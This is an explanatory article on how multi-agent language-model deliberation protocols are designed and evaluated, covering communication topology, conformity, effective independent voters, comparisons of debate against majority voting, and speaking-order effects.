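# Communication topology and protocol design for language-model deliberation

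## What a deliberation protocol specifies

In language-model deliberation, several language models work on the same question. Each model first answers alone, then reads what some of the others wrote and may revise its answer. After a set number of rounds, a rule turns the answers into a single result. Most of the literature calls this multi-agent debate, although the models usually have no sides to defend. An agent is one running instance of a language model, so three agents can be three copies of the same model. The agents working on one question form a panel, and an agent's peers are those whose answers it reads. The protocol is the set of rules for when each agent answers, which answers it reads and how the panel's answers become a single result.

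### One question, three agents, two rounds

An example question is how many posts a straight 30-metre fence needs, with a post every 3 metres and one at each end. The tempting answer is 10, but the right answer is 11 because ten gaps need eleven posts.

In round 1, three agents answer the question without seeing one another's answers. Agent A counts ten gaps, adds the post at the far end and writes 11. Agent B divides 30 by 3 and writes 10. Agent C lists the positions 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 30, counts them and writes 11. For round 2, an ordinary program assembles a new prompt for each agent, containing the question, the agent's own first answer, the other two agents' answers with their working, and an instruction to answer again. B reads the other two answers, finds the post it left out and switches to 11. A and C keep their answers. The program counts three votes for 11 and returns it.

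Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, describe the same loop as three steps: independent answers, revision after reading what connected peers wrote in the previous round, and a majority vote if the agents still differ. In their version all agents revise at once, so B would not see A's second answer until round 3. They also have the model generate text with some randomness so that the first answers differ. Papers count rounds differently. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, number the first answers as round 0, so their "three rounds" would be four if the first answers counted as round 1.

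The procedure has precedents in research on people. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch published experiments in which a person had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after several confederates of the experimenter had all named the same wrong line. People judging alone almost never made mistakes, but about a third of the answers given under this pressure matched the group's. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, to pool expert opinion without such pressure. The experts fill in a questionnaire separately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's replies, and fill it in again, over several rounds. Li and colleagues credit the language-model version to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du and colleagues, 2023), in which several instances of a model propose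 answers, then debate both the answers and the reasoning over multiple rounds to reach a common answer.

### The other kind of debate

The word "debate" also names an adversarial arrangement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one agent wins exactly what the other loses), so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

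Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their answers, but other designs assign the sides. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, describes a courtroom set-up in which one agent argues that a news item is fake and another that it is genuine. With assigned sides, some agent would have to defend the answer of 10 fence posts even if its own working gave a different number. On a deliberating panel, no agent has to defend an answer, and an agent loses nothing by changing its own.

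Evidence about opponents who argue before a judge is of little use for predicting how peers who read one another will perform, and the reverse is also true. Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, in which two agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels shown, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The experiment tested what a judge can learn from opponents who pick the evidence, not whether peers who read one another end up with better answers. Readers can't tell from the label "debate" which arrangement a paper studied, since Motger and colleagues found no accepted definition. Some researchers require the agents to reach a common answer, some do not, and some put a judge in charge of the exchange.

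### The parts a designer fixes

Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting decisions in any such system. Seven are enough to run the fence example. The survey found 151 designs in those 141 studies, and its counts show which options researchers usually choose.

The designer first chooses how many agents are on the panel, which model runs each, and whether their prompts give them different expertise or temperaments. All agents in a debate shared one model in 81.5% of the designs, while 27.8% mixed models; some studies tried both. The designer then decides how to collect the agents' first answers. Agents wrote simultaneously in 47.0% of designs and one after another in 42.4%. When agents take turns from the start, only the first speaker answers without seeing another agent's answer. If B had opened the fence discussion with a confident 10, A and C would have seen that number before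 starting their own count.

The network determines whose answers each agent reads. It linked every agent to every other in 72.2% of designs and stayed the same throughout the discussion in 88.7%.

A protocol also specifies whether an agent receives its peers' full text, a summary, or only their final answers. Full text is the most common choice (86.1%, against 10.6% for summaries). If B sees only the number 11 twice, it learns that it is outvoted, but if it also sees A's count of the gaps, it can find its mistake. Batra and colleagues tested the effects of answers and reasoning separately on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, by measuring how far a message moved the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own. The peers' bare answers moved the log-odds by 0.59, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Their reasoning with the final-answer line removed moved the log-odds by 1.31, a factor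 of about 3.7. Part of that larger effect may still come from the answer itself, since reasoning that ends in "ten gaps plus one" reveals the number.

A prompt can also label who wrote each text. It can mark one text as "your previous answer" and another as agent 2's, and it can describe agent 2 as an expert. Batra and colleagues found that relabelling a peer's text as the agent's own, without changing the text, led the agent to give it more weight.

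Finally, a protocol specifies when to stop and how to decide. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, notes that in almost all papers the exchange stops after a fixed number of iterations, so that it cannot run forever. He finds three common decision rules: a majority vote, a judge agent (a model that reads the answers or the discussion and picks the result), and consensus, meaning that no agent disagrees. A design that waits for consensus needs a fallback in case the agents never reach it. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, the agents decided collectively in 52.3% of designs and a judge decided in 39.1%.

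The usual combination is a fixed, fully connected network, full text, memory of the current discussion only, and a vote at the end. Motger and colleagues conclude that it spread by convention and that few studies compared it with anything else, so the percentages above should not be read as recommendations.

### The network as a graph

The network, or communication topology, has a simple mathematical form. Draw a point for each agent and a line between two agents who read each other. Li and colleagues measure how full such a drawing is by its density, the number of lines divided by the largest possible number:

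D = 2E / (V(V − 1))

E is the number of links and V is the number of agents. Each agent can pair with V − 1 others, but V(V − 1) counts every pair twice, so E is at most V(V − 1)/2.

With six agents, that maximum is 15. A fully connected panel has all 15 links, so D = 30/30 = 1. In a ring, each agent reads only its two neighbours, so there are 6 links and D = 12/30 = 2/5. Networks in which each agent reads four peers (12 links, D = 4/5) or three (9 links, D = 3/5) fall between these. A denser network also has more peer answers to process in every round after the first, with 30 for the fully connected panel and 12 for the ring. Li and colleagues found that the ring had similar accuracy in their tests.

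The number of agents, V, limits the choice of network. If every agent reads k peers, density is k/(V − 1), so a ring, in which each agent reads two peers, has density 2/(V − 1). With three agents the density is 1, so a ring is the same as the fully connected network, and the fence panel could not have used a ring to make its network sparser. With ten agents a ring has density 2/9.

In some networks, agent A reads B but B does not read A. Both Tillmann and Motger et al. draw the network with arrows for this reason. The maximum is then V(V − 1) arrows, and the density formula loses its factor of 2. A six-agent ring in which each agent reads only the one before it has 6 of 30 possible arrows, a density of 1/5. Anyone comparing densities across papers has to check which formula each paper uses.

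Density also omits much of a network's structure, including whether an answer can reach every agent. Six agents in a ring and six agents in two separate triangles both have 6 links and a density of 2/5. An answer can eventually influence everyone in the ring, but in the triangles it can influence only the agents in its own triangle.

### Conformity

If C makes the same mistake as B in the fence example, A has 11 and both B and C have 10. In round 2, A sees that its two peers agree on 10. If A switches to 10, the panel returns 10 unanimously, which is a case of wrong unanimity.

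Conformity is an agent's tendency to switch to a peer's or the majority's answer, whether or not that answer is right. B's switch to 11 in the first version and A's switch to 10 in the second are both examples. One is a correction and the other an error, but an observer who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which is which, because in both cases one agent joins two others. Judging whether a high rate of conformity is good or bad therefore requires counting how many switches were corrections and how many were errors.

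Suppose three agents split two to one on 100 questions, with the pair right on 70 and the lone agent right on the other 30, and the lone agent always adopts the pair's answer. This corrects 70 individual answers and introduces 30 errors, so the share of individual answers that are right rises from 57% (170 of 300) to 70% (210 of 300). The majority vote is still right on the same 70 questions, because joining the majority cannot change which answer wins, and the 30 wrong majorities become unanimous. The vote improves only on questions where a lone agent with the right answer persuades at least one of the other two. But Batra and colleagues found that when a two-to-one split ended in unanimity, the original majority's answer prevailed in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

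Language models change some answers whenever they get a second attempt, even without reading their peers' answers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate raised the share of unanimous panels from 39.5% to 95.2% on a fixed set of 291 cases. On a separate matched set of 280, a prompt to take a second look, without any peer answers, reproduced 79.6% of that increase. A study of conformity therefore needs a reflection control, a run in which the agents revise equally often without seeing any peer's response, and should attribute only the difference between the two runs to peer influence.

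### How many independent voters a panel is worth

A majority vote corrects mistakes because different voters make different ones. If each of three agents is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

The usual measure of where a panel stands between these extremes is its effective number of independent voters:

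K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

K is the number of agents, each scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong. Each agent's score has variance s², and r is the correlation between two agents' scores over many questions. If the scores are independent, their average has variance s²/K. If every pair has correlation r, the shared variation does not cancel, and the variance of the average is (s²/K)(1 + (K − 1)r). Setting this equal to s²/n gives n = K/(1 + (K − 1)r), the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance.

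For three agents and r = 0.25, the result is 3/1.5 = 2.0. For r = 0.9 it is 3/2.8 = 1.07.

| Correlation r | Effective voters (K = 3) | Majority accuracy, each agent right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 78.4% |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 73.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 70.0% |

The last column uses a model of correlated votes from *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In this model, each question has its own probability of being answered correctly, and these probabilities spread further apart as r grows. At r = 0.9, the vote improves very little on a single agent. Correlations that high do occur. Batra and colleagues estimate that their three-agent panels had between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of exchange.

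Adding agents brings diminishing returns because, as Yu and colleagues emphasise, the formula approaches a ceiling of 1/r as K grows. At r = 0.25, nine agents are equivalent to 3.0 voters and thirty to 3.6, and the ceiling is 4.

The formula assumes that all pairs of agents are about equally correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, checked this on nine models that judged the same items without discussion. Pairwise correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391. The formula gave 2.18 effective voters and a method that does not need the assumption gave 2.16, so moderately uneven correlations had little effect on the estimate in this case.

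Kohli's models never read one another, so their correlation shows that r alone cannot reveal whether agents influenced each other. Agents can be right and wrong together because they copied, because some questions are hard for all of them, or because they learned the same mistakes in training. Measuring how much correlation the discussion added requires a comparison with a run without exchange. A low effective number also does not mean that the answers are bad. If A's count of the fence gaps convinces both peers, and sound working wins on most other questions too, the agents become both more accurate and more correlated. Their three matching answers then deserve little more trust than A's working does alone.

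## Deciding whether the agents should talk at all

Once the agents have written their first answers, a program can take a majority vote. Letting the agents read one another's answers takes more computation, so discussion is worthwhile only if it beats that vote. Many evaluations instead compare the panel with one answer from one agent. That baseline is too weak because a panel benefits from answering several times even if its agents never communicate. A majority vote also uses several agents' answers, so comparing the panel with it isolates the effect of discussion.

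### The vote as a baseline

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made this comparison with five copies of a small open model, first Qwen2.5-7B and then Llama 3.1-8B. The seven question sets covered arithmetic expressions, school maths problems (GSM8K), exams in medicine and formal logic, two tests of common sense, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. In the main fully connected version, the agents wrote first answers and then revised them twice, for three rounds in total.

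*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a study of how to compare multi-agent systems fairly, found that debate beat a single answer but lost to a vote over the debate's five first answers. Averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs, the single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5% and the vote 74.7%. The vote used no extra computation, since every debate starts by producing those five answers.

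The average hides a large difference between kinds of question, which appears when the benchmark scores of Choi and colleagues are split in two:

| Questions | Single answer | Vote of five | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 pairs | 0.670 | 0.747 | 0.715 |
| Arithmetic and GSM8K (4 pairs) | 0.789 | 0.923 | 0.815 |
| The other five benchmarks (10 pairs) | 0.623 | 0.676 | 0.675 |

Nearly all of debate's deficit against voting comes from the arithmetic and school maths problems. One likely reason is that wrong numerical answers tend to differ from each other, so two or three matching right answers can easily win the vote. On the other benchmarks, where the agents choose from a short list of options, debate and voting performed equally well on average, but debate used several times as much compute.

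Choi and colleagues also found that the result depends on how a program extracts the final answer from an agent's text. When they told agents to put the answer in a fixed format, Qwen's vote scored 94.0% on GSM8K and the debate scored 88.7%. With the extraction rule from the 2023 paper by Du and colleagues that introduced multi-agent debate, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%. That rule missed more correct answers in the agents' first responses than in their responses after discussion, so some reported gains from debate may come from better formatting rather than more correct answers.

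Using a larger model changed the results little. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, debate scored slightly higher than voting on one of four benchmarks, 87.8% to 87.2%, and tied or trailed on the other three.

The vote is a strong baseline because it magnifies a small lead. If 25 independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-answer question, their majority is right 85% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that if the agents answer independently and the right answer is the most probable one, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as agents are added, even if each is right less than half the time. Real panels fall short of this because their agents' errors are correlated.

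Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also checked how often the choice of baseline changes a published finding. He extracted 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. Five of the studies reported both a single answer and some pooling of separate samples, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it did not beat the pooled samples. Most of those 53 leads over the single answer were small enough to be noise. Across the eight studies with pooled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points below the baseline on average, and they averaged below it in every study. In the ninth study they averaged 2.0 points above the baseline, but that study did not match computation question by question.

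These averages need some caution because six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and some of the systems divide up a task instead of deliberating on one question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi could isolate debate-based systems in three of the studies, where they led the pooled samples in 17% to 21% of comparisons. Debate sometimes wins, but a designer shouldn't assume it will without testing it.

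### Why exchange can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the weak results. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5 = 0.6 in the right answer. In general, if a is the count for the right answer and S is the sum of all the counts, the belief is

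p = a / S

The agent's answers vary from run to run, as a language model's do. In the mathematical model, the agent first draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose shape depends on the counts, and then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of a right answer is p.

The agent next reads n peers and adds 1 to the count of an answer each time a peer gives it. If X of the peers are right, the new belief is (a + X) / (S + n). Peer j is right with probability pⱼ, so the expected value of X is the sum of these probabilities, or n times their average q. The expected new belief is therefore

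(a + nq) / (S + n) = (pS + nq) / (S + n)

When the peers' average belief q equals the agent's own belief p, the agent's expected belief after reading is p(S + n) / (S + n) = p, the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

If the agent with counts (3, 2) hears from two peers who are each right with probability 0.6, the expected number of right answers is 1.2, so its expected belief stays at (3 + 1.2) / 7 = 0.6. In any one run, the belief rises to 5/7 (0.71) if both peers are right, and falls to 4/7 (0.57) if one is right or 3/7 (0.43) if neither is. If the peers answer independently, these cases have probabilities of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, and the weighted average of the beliefs is 0.6. Choi and colleagues also let the agent count its own previous answer, which gives (3 + 1.8) / 8 = 0.6.

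A vote can still become less accurate after the exchange, because the agents have read the same answers. Suppose three agents all start with counts (3, 2), and each adds all three first answers to its counts. A vote over the first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After one exchange, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the agents' beliefs are correlated and the vote is right only 64.2% of the time. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related upper bound on the vote's error rate, which is inversely proportional to the effective number of independent voters.

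The theorem makes the strong simplifying assumption that an agent counts its peers' answers and ignores their arguments, so a correct count of the fence gaps gets the same weight as a careless division. Batra and colleagues found that real agents do react to reasoning. The theorem therefore describes what happens when agents can't tell good reasoning from bad, but it doesn't prove that real agents can't.

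Choi and colleagues tested the prediction that debate leaves average accuracy unchanged by measuring the agents' average accuracy before voting over five rounds. Most of the curves are nearly flat, although Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The curves seem to start after the first exchange, since the paper numbers first answers as round 0 and the curves begin at round 1. On GSM8K, Qwen's agents start at 77.4%, whereas the same model answering alone averaged 87.1%. If the first exchange caused that drop, reading peers' answers lowered accuracy before the curves begin, which the prediction does not explain.

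### What breaks the balance

The martingale result for an individual agent requires its peers' average belief to equal its own. Identical agents in a fully connected network meet this condition, because they start with the same counts and all add the same answers. When the condition fails, the agent's expected belief changes by

n(q − p) / (S + n)

so it moves towards the average of its peers. Weak agents gain from strong peers, and strong agents lose. Suppose three fully connected agents have total counts of 5 each and beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and each counts all three answers. Their expected beliefs after one exchange are 0.725, 0.6 and 0.475. The average is still 0.6. Mixing strong and weak agents therefore breaks the condition for each agent without helping the panel as a whole, as long as every agent's total count is the same.

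A sparse network can violate the condition even when the agents start out identical. In Choi and colleagues' example, four agents in a ring each start with one count for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and only agent 1 answers correctly. Agent 1 and its two neighbours see that answer and update to a belief of 2/5 in the right answer, while the agent opposite updates to 1/5. In the next exchange, the opposite agent's expected belief rises because its neighbours are better informed, while its neighbours' expected beliefs fall. The average across the four agents again stays the same.

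The average rises only if something favours right answers over wrong ones. Liu and colleagues add extra counts for the agent's own assessment of what it has read, which they call private critique. Suppose the agent with counts (3, 2) reads its two peers and then adds one count from its critique, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer on average. Its expected belief rises from 0.6 to (3 + 1.2 + 0.8) / 8 = 0.625, because the critique puts more weight on the right answer than its current belief does. If the critique were no better than that belief, there would be no gain. Each further exchange adds less because the total count keeps growing, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a level of accuracy above which another round is likely to do harm.

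Choi and colleagues tested how much favouring right answers could help. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it from then on. This needs the answer key, so nobody could use it in practice, but it raised Qwen's accuracy in formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3% after five exchanges. They then tried two rules that used the majority answer in place of the key. Under the first, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority. Under the second, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. With two exchanges in a fully connected network, these rules raised Qwen's average over the seven benchmarks from about 73% to 76%. The plain vote scored 76.9%, so the rules only recovered most of the accuracy lost through the exchange.

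More varied first answers and better-calibrated confidence might also break the balance. Zhu and colleagues (2026), cited in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, attribute the weakness of ordinary debate to the lack of both.

### The theorem on the other side

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion and presents a proof that debate can beat a static vote. This description follows the restatement of the theorem in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which also compares the theorem with the martingale result.

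In Hu and colleagues' model, each response is produced by a hidden concept, roughly a way of understanding the question. An agent reads the responses and infers which concept best explains them. Each response counts in proportion to how much more probable it is under one concept than another, so a detailed response can outweigh several vague ones.

In the fence example, the wrong concept is that the number of posts equals the number of gaps, and the right one is that it equals the gaps plus one. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between them. Two peers simply divide and answer 10, and each response is 1.5 times as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one. A third peer lists all eleven positions, which is ten times as probable under the right concept. The odds in favour of the right concept are then 10 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 0.82. A vote over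 the same three answers would return 10.

The theorem requires at least one of the first answers to fit the true concept better than any other concept. Hu and colleagues show that expected accuracy in the next round is higher when the pool contains such an answer. This doesn't show that debate beats a vote, because a vote also does better when an agent is right. A second result compares debate with a vote, under further regularity conditions. It applies to a real panel only if the agents weigh evidence roughly as they do in the theoretical model. An agent that finds a confident wrong derivation more convincing than a correct one would raise the odds it assigns to a wrong concept.

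The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Choi and colleagues assume that agents count how many of them give each answer, while Hu and colleagues assume that agents can recognise a response that points to the truth. Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should discuss a question only when discussion is likely to correct an error. In their system, one agent answers first, and the program stops if the model assigned high probability to the words of that answer. Otherwise, the agent consults one peer at a time.

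The tests used two commercial models from 2024 and 2025, with a vote of seven samples and an ordinary three-agent debate for comparison. On a set of 500 maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% alone, 86.4% with the vote and 74.8% with the debate. On harder maths problems, GPT-4.1 mini scored 79.8% alone, 84.7% with the vote and 86.4% with the debate. The debate's higher score there took about 29,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question, compared with 11,700 for the vote.

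The selective system scored 87.2% with Gemini on the 500 problems and used about 1,100 tokens per question. Five runs of it followed by a vote scored 88.0% with 5,400 tokens, against 86.4% for the ordinary vote with 5,200. The lead of eight questions is too small to establish which method is more accurate. But a single selective run used about a fifth as many tokens as the ordinary vote, which makes selective exchange worth testing wherever a program can read the model's probabilities.

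### Giving the vote as many tokens as the debate

If a vote among five agents beats a debate among five, the debate did not help, because the vote also used fewer tokens. If the debate wins, the vote may just have had too few samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule based on this asymmetry. A comparison can show that communication helped only if the baseline used at least as much of the resource in question as the debate, and can show that it did not help only if the baseline used no more. Under this rule, the debates in Choi and colleagues' paper failed to beat the vote in 8 of the 14 pairs. The other 6 are undecided because the debate scored higher but also used more tokens.

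He gives a formula for the number of separate samples that cost as many tokens as a debate. Suppose one sample has a prompt of c tokens and a completion of ℓ tokens, the completion being the text that the model writes. K agents writing in T rounds, with the first answers as round 1, use KT(c + ℓ) tokens before anyone reads a peer. In each of the T − 1 later rounds, K agents each read K − 1 messages of ℓ tokens, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ. Dividing the total by c + ℓ, the cost of one sample, gives

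KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the completion's share of one sample's tokens, ℓ / (c + ℓ), not the correlation r used for effective voters. With K = 5, T = 3 and r = 0.185, the result is 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.185 = 22.4, so the fair comparison for this five-agent debate is a vote of about 22 samples. If the completion makes up half of the tokens, the fair comparison is a vote of 35 samples. If agents reread every earlier message, including their own, the result for r = 0.185 rises to 28.9.

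Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a comparison with Llama 3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Five agents debated for three rounds and were right on 56.7% of the questions, using 19,571 tokens per question. One sample used 874 tokens, so the debate used as many tokens as 22.4 samples. A vote of only 16 samples was right on 58.1%. The estimated difference, debate minus vote, was −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one. When he later extended the pool to 24 samples, the estimate became −2.6 points.

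A more useful comparison for a designer may be between the full debate and a vote on the first answers from the same runs. Stopping at that vote would have saved 78.4% of the tokens and changed accuracy by an estimated −0.8 points (interval −5.1 to +3.4). Discussion also made the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. The debate ended with a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

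He also ran a placebo debate, in which the agents read messages about other questions. It scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate, so most of the debate's accuracy did not depend on what the peers wrote about the question. These results all come from one small model, and a stronger one might make better use of its peers' messages. Token counts also don't measure running time. The samples for a vote can run at the same time, but each round of a debate has to wait for the one before it.

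### Shared and split evidence

In most of these experiments every agent received the same question and the same information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion cannot add information in that case. Let Y be the right answer, let Z be the evidence that all agents share, and let X₁ to X_K be the evidence that each agent holds privately. If the private evidence tells nothing about Y beyond what Z already tells, then neither does any transcript of the discussion. In symbols,

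if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | Z) = 0, then I(Y; transcript | Z) = 0

where I(Y; X | Z) measures how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. The proof is short. The agents build the transcript from the shared evidence, their private evidence and random choices that have no connection to the right answer. Processing evidence cannot create information about Y that the evidence did not contain, a standard result called the data processing inequality.

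This proposition is about a perfect reasoner, who would extract everything from the question at once. The fence question determines that the answer is 11, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from A's count of the gaps. Agent B is a language model with limited computation, and it wrote 10 even though it had all the information. Reading A's working could help B by supplying computation that B had not done. But a longer attempt by B alone, or a vote over more samples, would also have added computation. Only experiments can show which of these makes the best use of a given number of tokens.

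When agents hold different evidence, discussion can let them answer questions that they could not answer reliably by voting. Suppose three agents each see one random digit, 0 or 1, and must decide whether the sum of the digits is odd. Each agent alone can only guess, and a vote over their guesses is no better than a guess, but if they share all three digits they can answer correctly every time.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split evidence among five agents in a task based on the hidden-profile experiments that psychologists use on human groups. The agents had to choose one of four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, the decoy. Another six facts favoured the right candidate, but each agent saw only two of those. Across 200 such problems, the debating agents were right 18.2% of the time, while a vote over five separate answers was right 7.7% of the time. A vote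 over 30 samples, which used nearly the same number of tokens as the debate, was right only 1.0% of the time, because each added sample made the decoy more certain to win.

The debate beat the vote at a similar budget, but random guessing would have scored 25%, and the placebo debate scored 24.8%. The agents needed to share their private facts, but all five mentioned both of theirs in only 6% of the problems. About 79% of first answers named the decoy, and agreement on it kept the agents from using the facts they had. An agent whose four peers also named the decoy moved away from it only 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the peer messages came from other problems.

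A single agent that received all ten facts in one prompt was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604. A designer who can put all the evidence in one prompt should do that before considering a discussion. If the evidence has to stay split, the protocol should at least require each agent to list its private facts before it names an answer, and the designer should check that the lists are complete.

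## Collecting first answers before any exchange

In the fence example, each agent answered before reading a peer's answer. A program enforces this order by storing each first answer with its working and building the round-2 prompts only after all the first answers have arrived. If agents see earlier answers while writing their own, the panel has no independent first answers to vote on.

### Answering together or in turn

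The main alternative is to let agents speak one after another, each reading everything written so far. Motger and colleagues describe designs with a fixed order, a random order, and a coordinating agent that picks the next speaker. Over many questions, a random order spreads the advantage of going first across agents, but on any one question, later speakers have still read the earlier answers before giving their own.

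Letting agents see earlier answers before giving their own can make their majority vote less accurate. If three agents answer two-option questions independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Now suppose they answer in turn, and a later agent who disagrees with the first speaker switches to the first speaker's answer half the time. If the first speaker is right, each later agent is right with probability 0.85, and the majority is right unless both later agents are wrong, which gives 0.9775. If the first speaker is wrong, each later agent is right with probability 0.35, and the majority is right only if both are, which gives 0.1225. The majority is therefore right 0.7 × 0.9775 + 0.3 × 0.1225 = 72.1% of the time. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, so the loss comes entirely from the correlation between their answers, which reduces the panel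 from 3 effective independent voters to 1.6.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compared simultaneous and sequential answers in debates about moral dilemmas. The agents reached consensus substantially more often when they gave their verdicts in turn. When Claude spoke before GPT, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, compared with 40% when GPT spoke first. GPT tended to keep its own verdict when both models answered at once but conformed when it spoke second. A model's conformity under one arrangement therefore doesn't reliably predict its conformity under the other.

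Order can still have an effect when answers are collected simultaneously, because the round-2 prompt has to list them in some sequence. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) reports that answers placed later in the prompt had more influence in the experiments in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025). When *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) shuffled the list, the conformity rate fell only from 29.2% to 27.2%. The findings are compatible, since influence can shift from one peer to another while the overall conformity rate stays steady. Shuffling the list separately for each agent takes almost no extra compute and prevents the same peer from always getting the favoured position.

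### First-speaker bias

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of speaking first. Each of their panels had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. They built ten panels from seven models and gave each the same 798 multiple-choice questions in algebra, graduate-level science and other academic subjects. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the panel's answer was the majority vote over their final answers. The stronger model spoke before the two weaker ones in one version and after them in the other.

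The researchers also had each model answer every question alone. They then selected the questions on which the strong and weak models' solo answers differed and the panel's final answer matched one of the two, about 45% of the total. The strong agent's influence is the share of these questions on which the panel's final answer matched the strong model's.

| Speaking order and prompt | Strong agent's influence | Panel accuracy |
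|---|---|---|
| Strong agent last | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent last, prompted to be less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| The same, with weak agents prompted to be more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| Strong agent first | 79.8% | 68.8% |

Moving the strong agent from last to first raised its influence by 21 points but panel accuracy by only 2.3. Accuracy rose less because the 21 points apply to fewer than half of the questions, so the order changed the outcome on about 9 questions in 100. On some of those, the weak agents had been right or both sides had been wrong. The effect of order on influence was about 0.4 points smaller for each extra point of the strong model's lead in solo accuracy.

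The term "first-speaker bias" slightly overstates what this design can show. A strong agent that speaks last reads two messages from copies of one model, which will often agree, so it faces a majority as well as opponents that answered first. Placing the strong agent in the middle, or having all agents give their first answers simultaneously, would help to separate the effect of the majority from the effect of speaking order, but the study tested neither.

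The proposed remedy is a personality prompt based on the Big Five, a standard model of human personality. Telling the strong agent to be low in agreeableness recovered a little under half of the lost influence and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Making the weak agents less agreeable lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and making the strong one more agreeable lowered it by 5.1. Prompts about extraversion mostly changed how much the agents wrote. To use the remedy, a designer has to know which agent is strongest. A designer who knows that can do slightly better by letting that agent speak first, without any personality prompt.

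### Six peers who have already answered

Xu and colleagues' agents could persuade one another with reasons. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested agents whose peers gave only answers. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language. The tested agent answers last, after six scripted peers have each named an option. The set-up follows Asch's experiments, and by default all six peers name the same option.

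BenchForm has five protocols. In the Raw protocol the agent answers alone, and the other four add peers. For the three protocols meant to mislead the agent, the conformity rate is

(questions right alone but wrong with peers) / (questions right alone)

For Correct Guidance, the rate is the share of questions wrong alone that become right.

| Protocol | What the six peers answer | GPT-4o | Qwen2-72B | Llama 3.1-405B |
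|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Guidance | The right option | 53.0% | 56.1% | 29.0% |
| Wrong Guidance | A wrong option | 24.4% | 28.9% | 10.0% |
| Trust | Right on five earlier questions, then wrong | 37.9% | 30.5% | 15.3% |
| Doubt | Wrong on five earlier questions, then right | 26.6% | 30.0% | 43.2% |

GPT-4o answered 72.3% of the questions correctly alone and 56.8% after six peers gave wrong answers. Small models could be much easier to sway. Qwen2-7B gave up about 95% of its right answers under Wrong Guidance and corrected over 98% of its wrong ones under Correct Guidance, so it followed its peers almost regardless of whether they were right.

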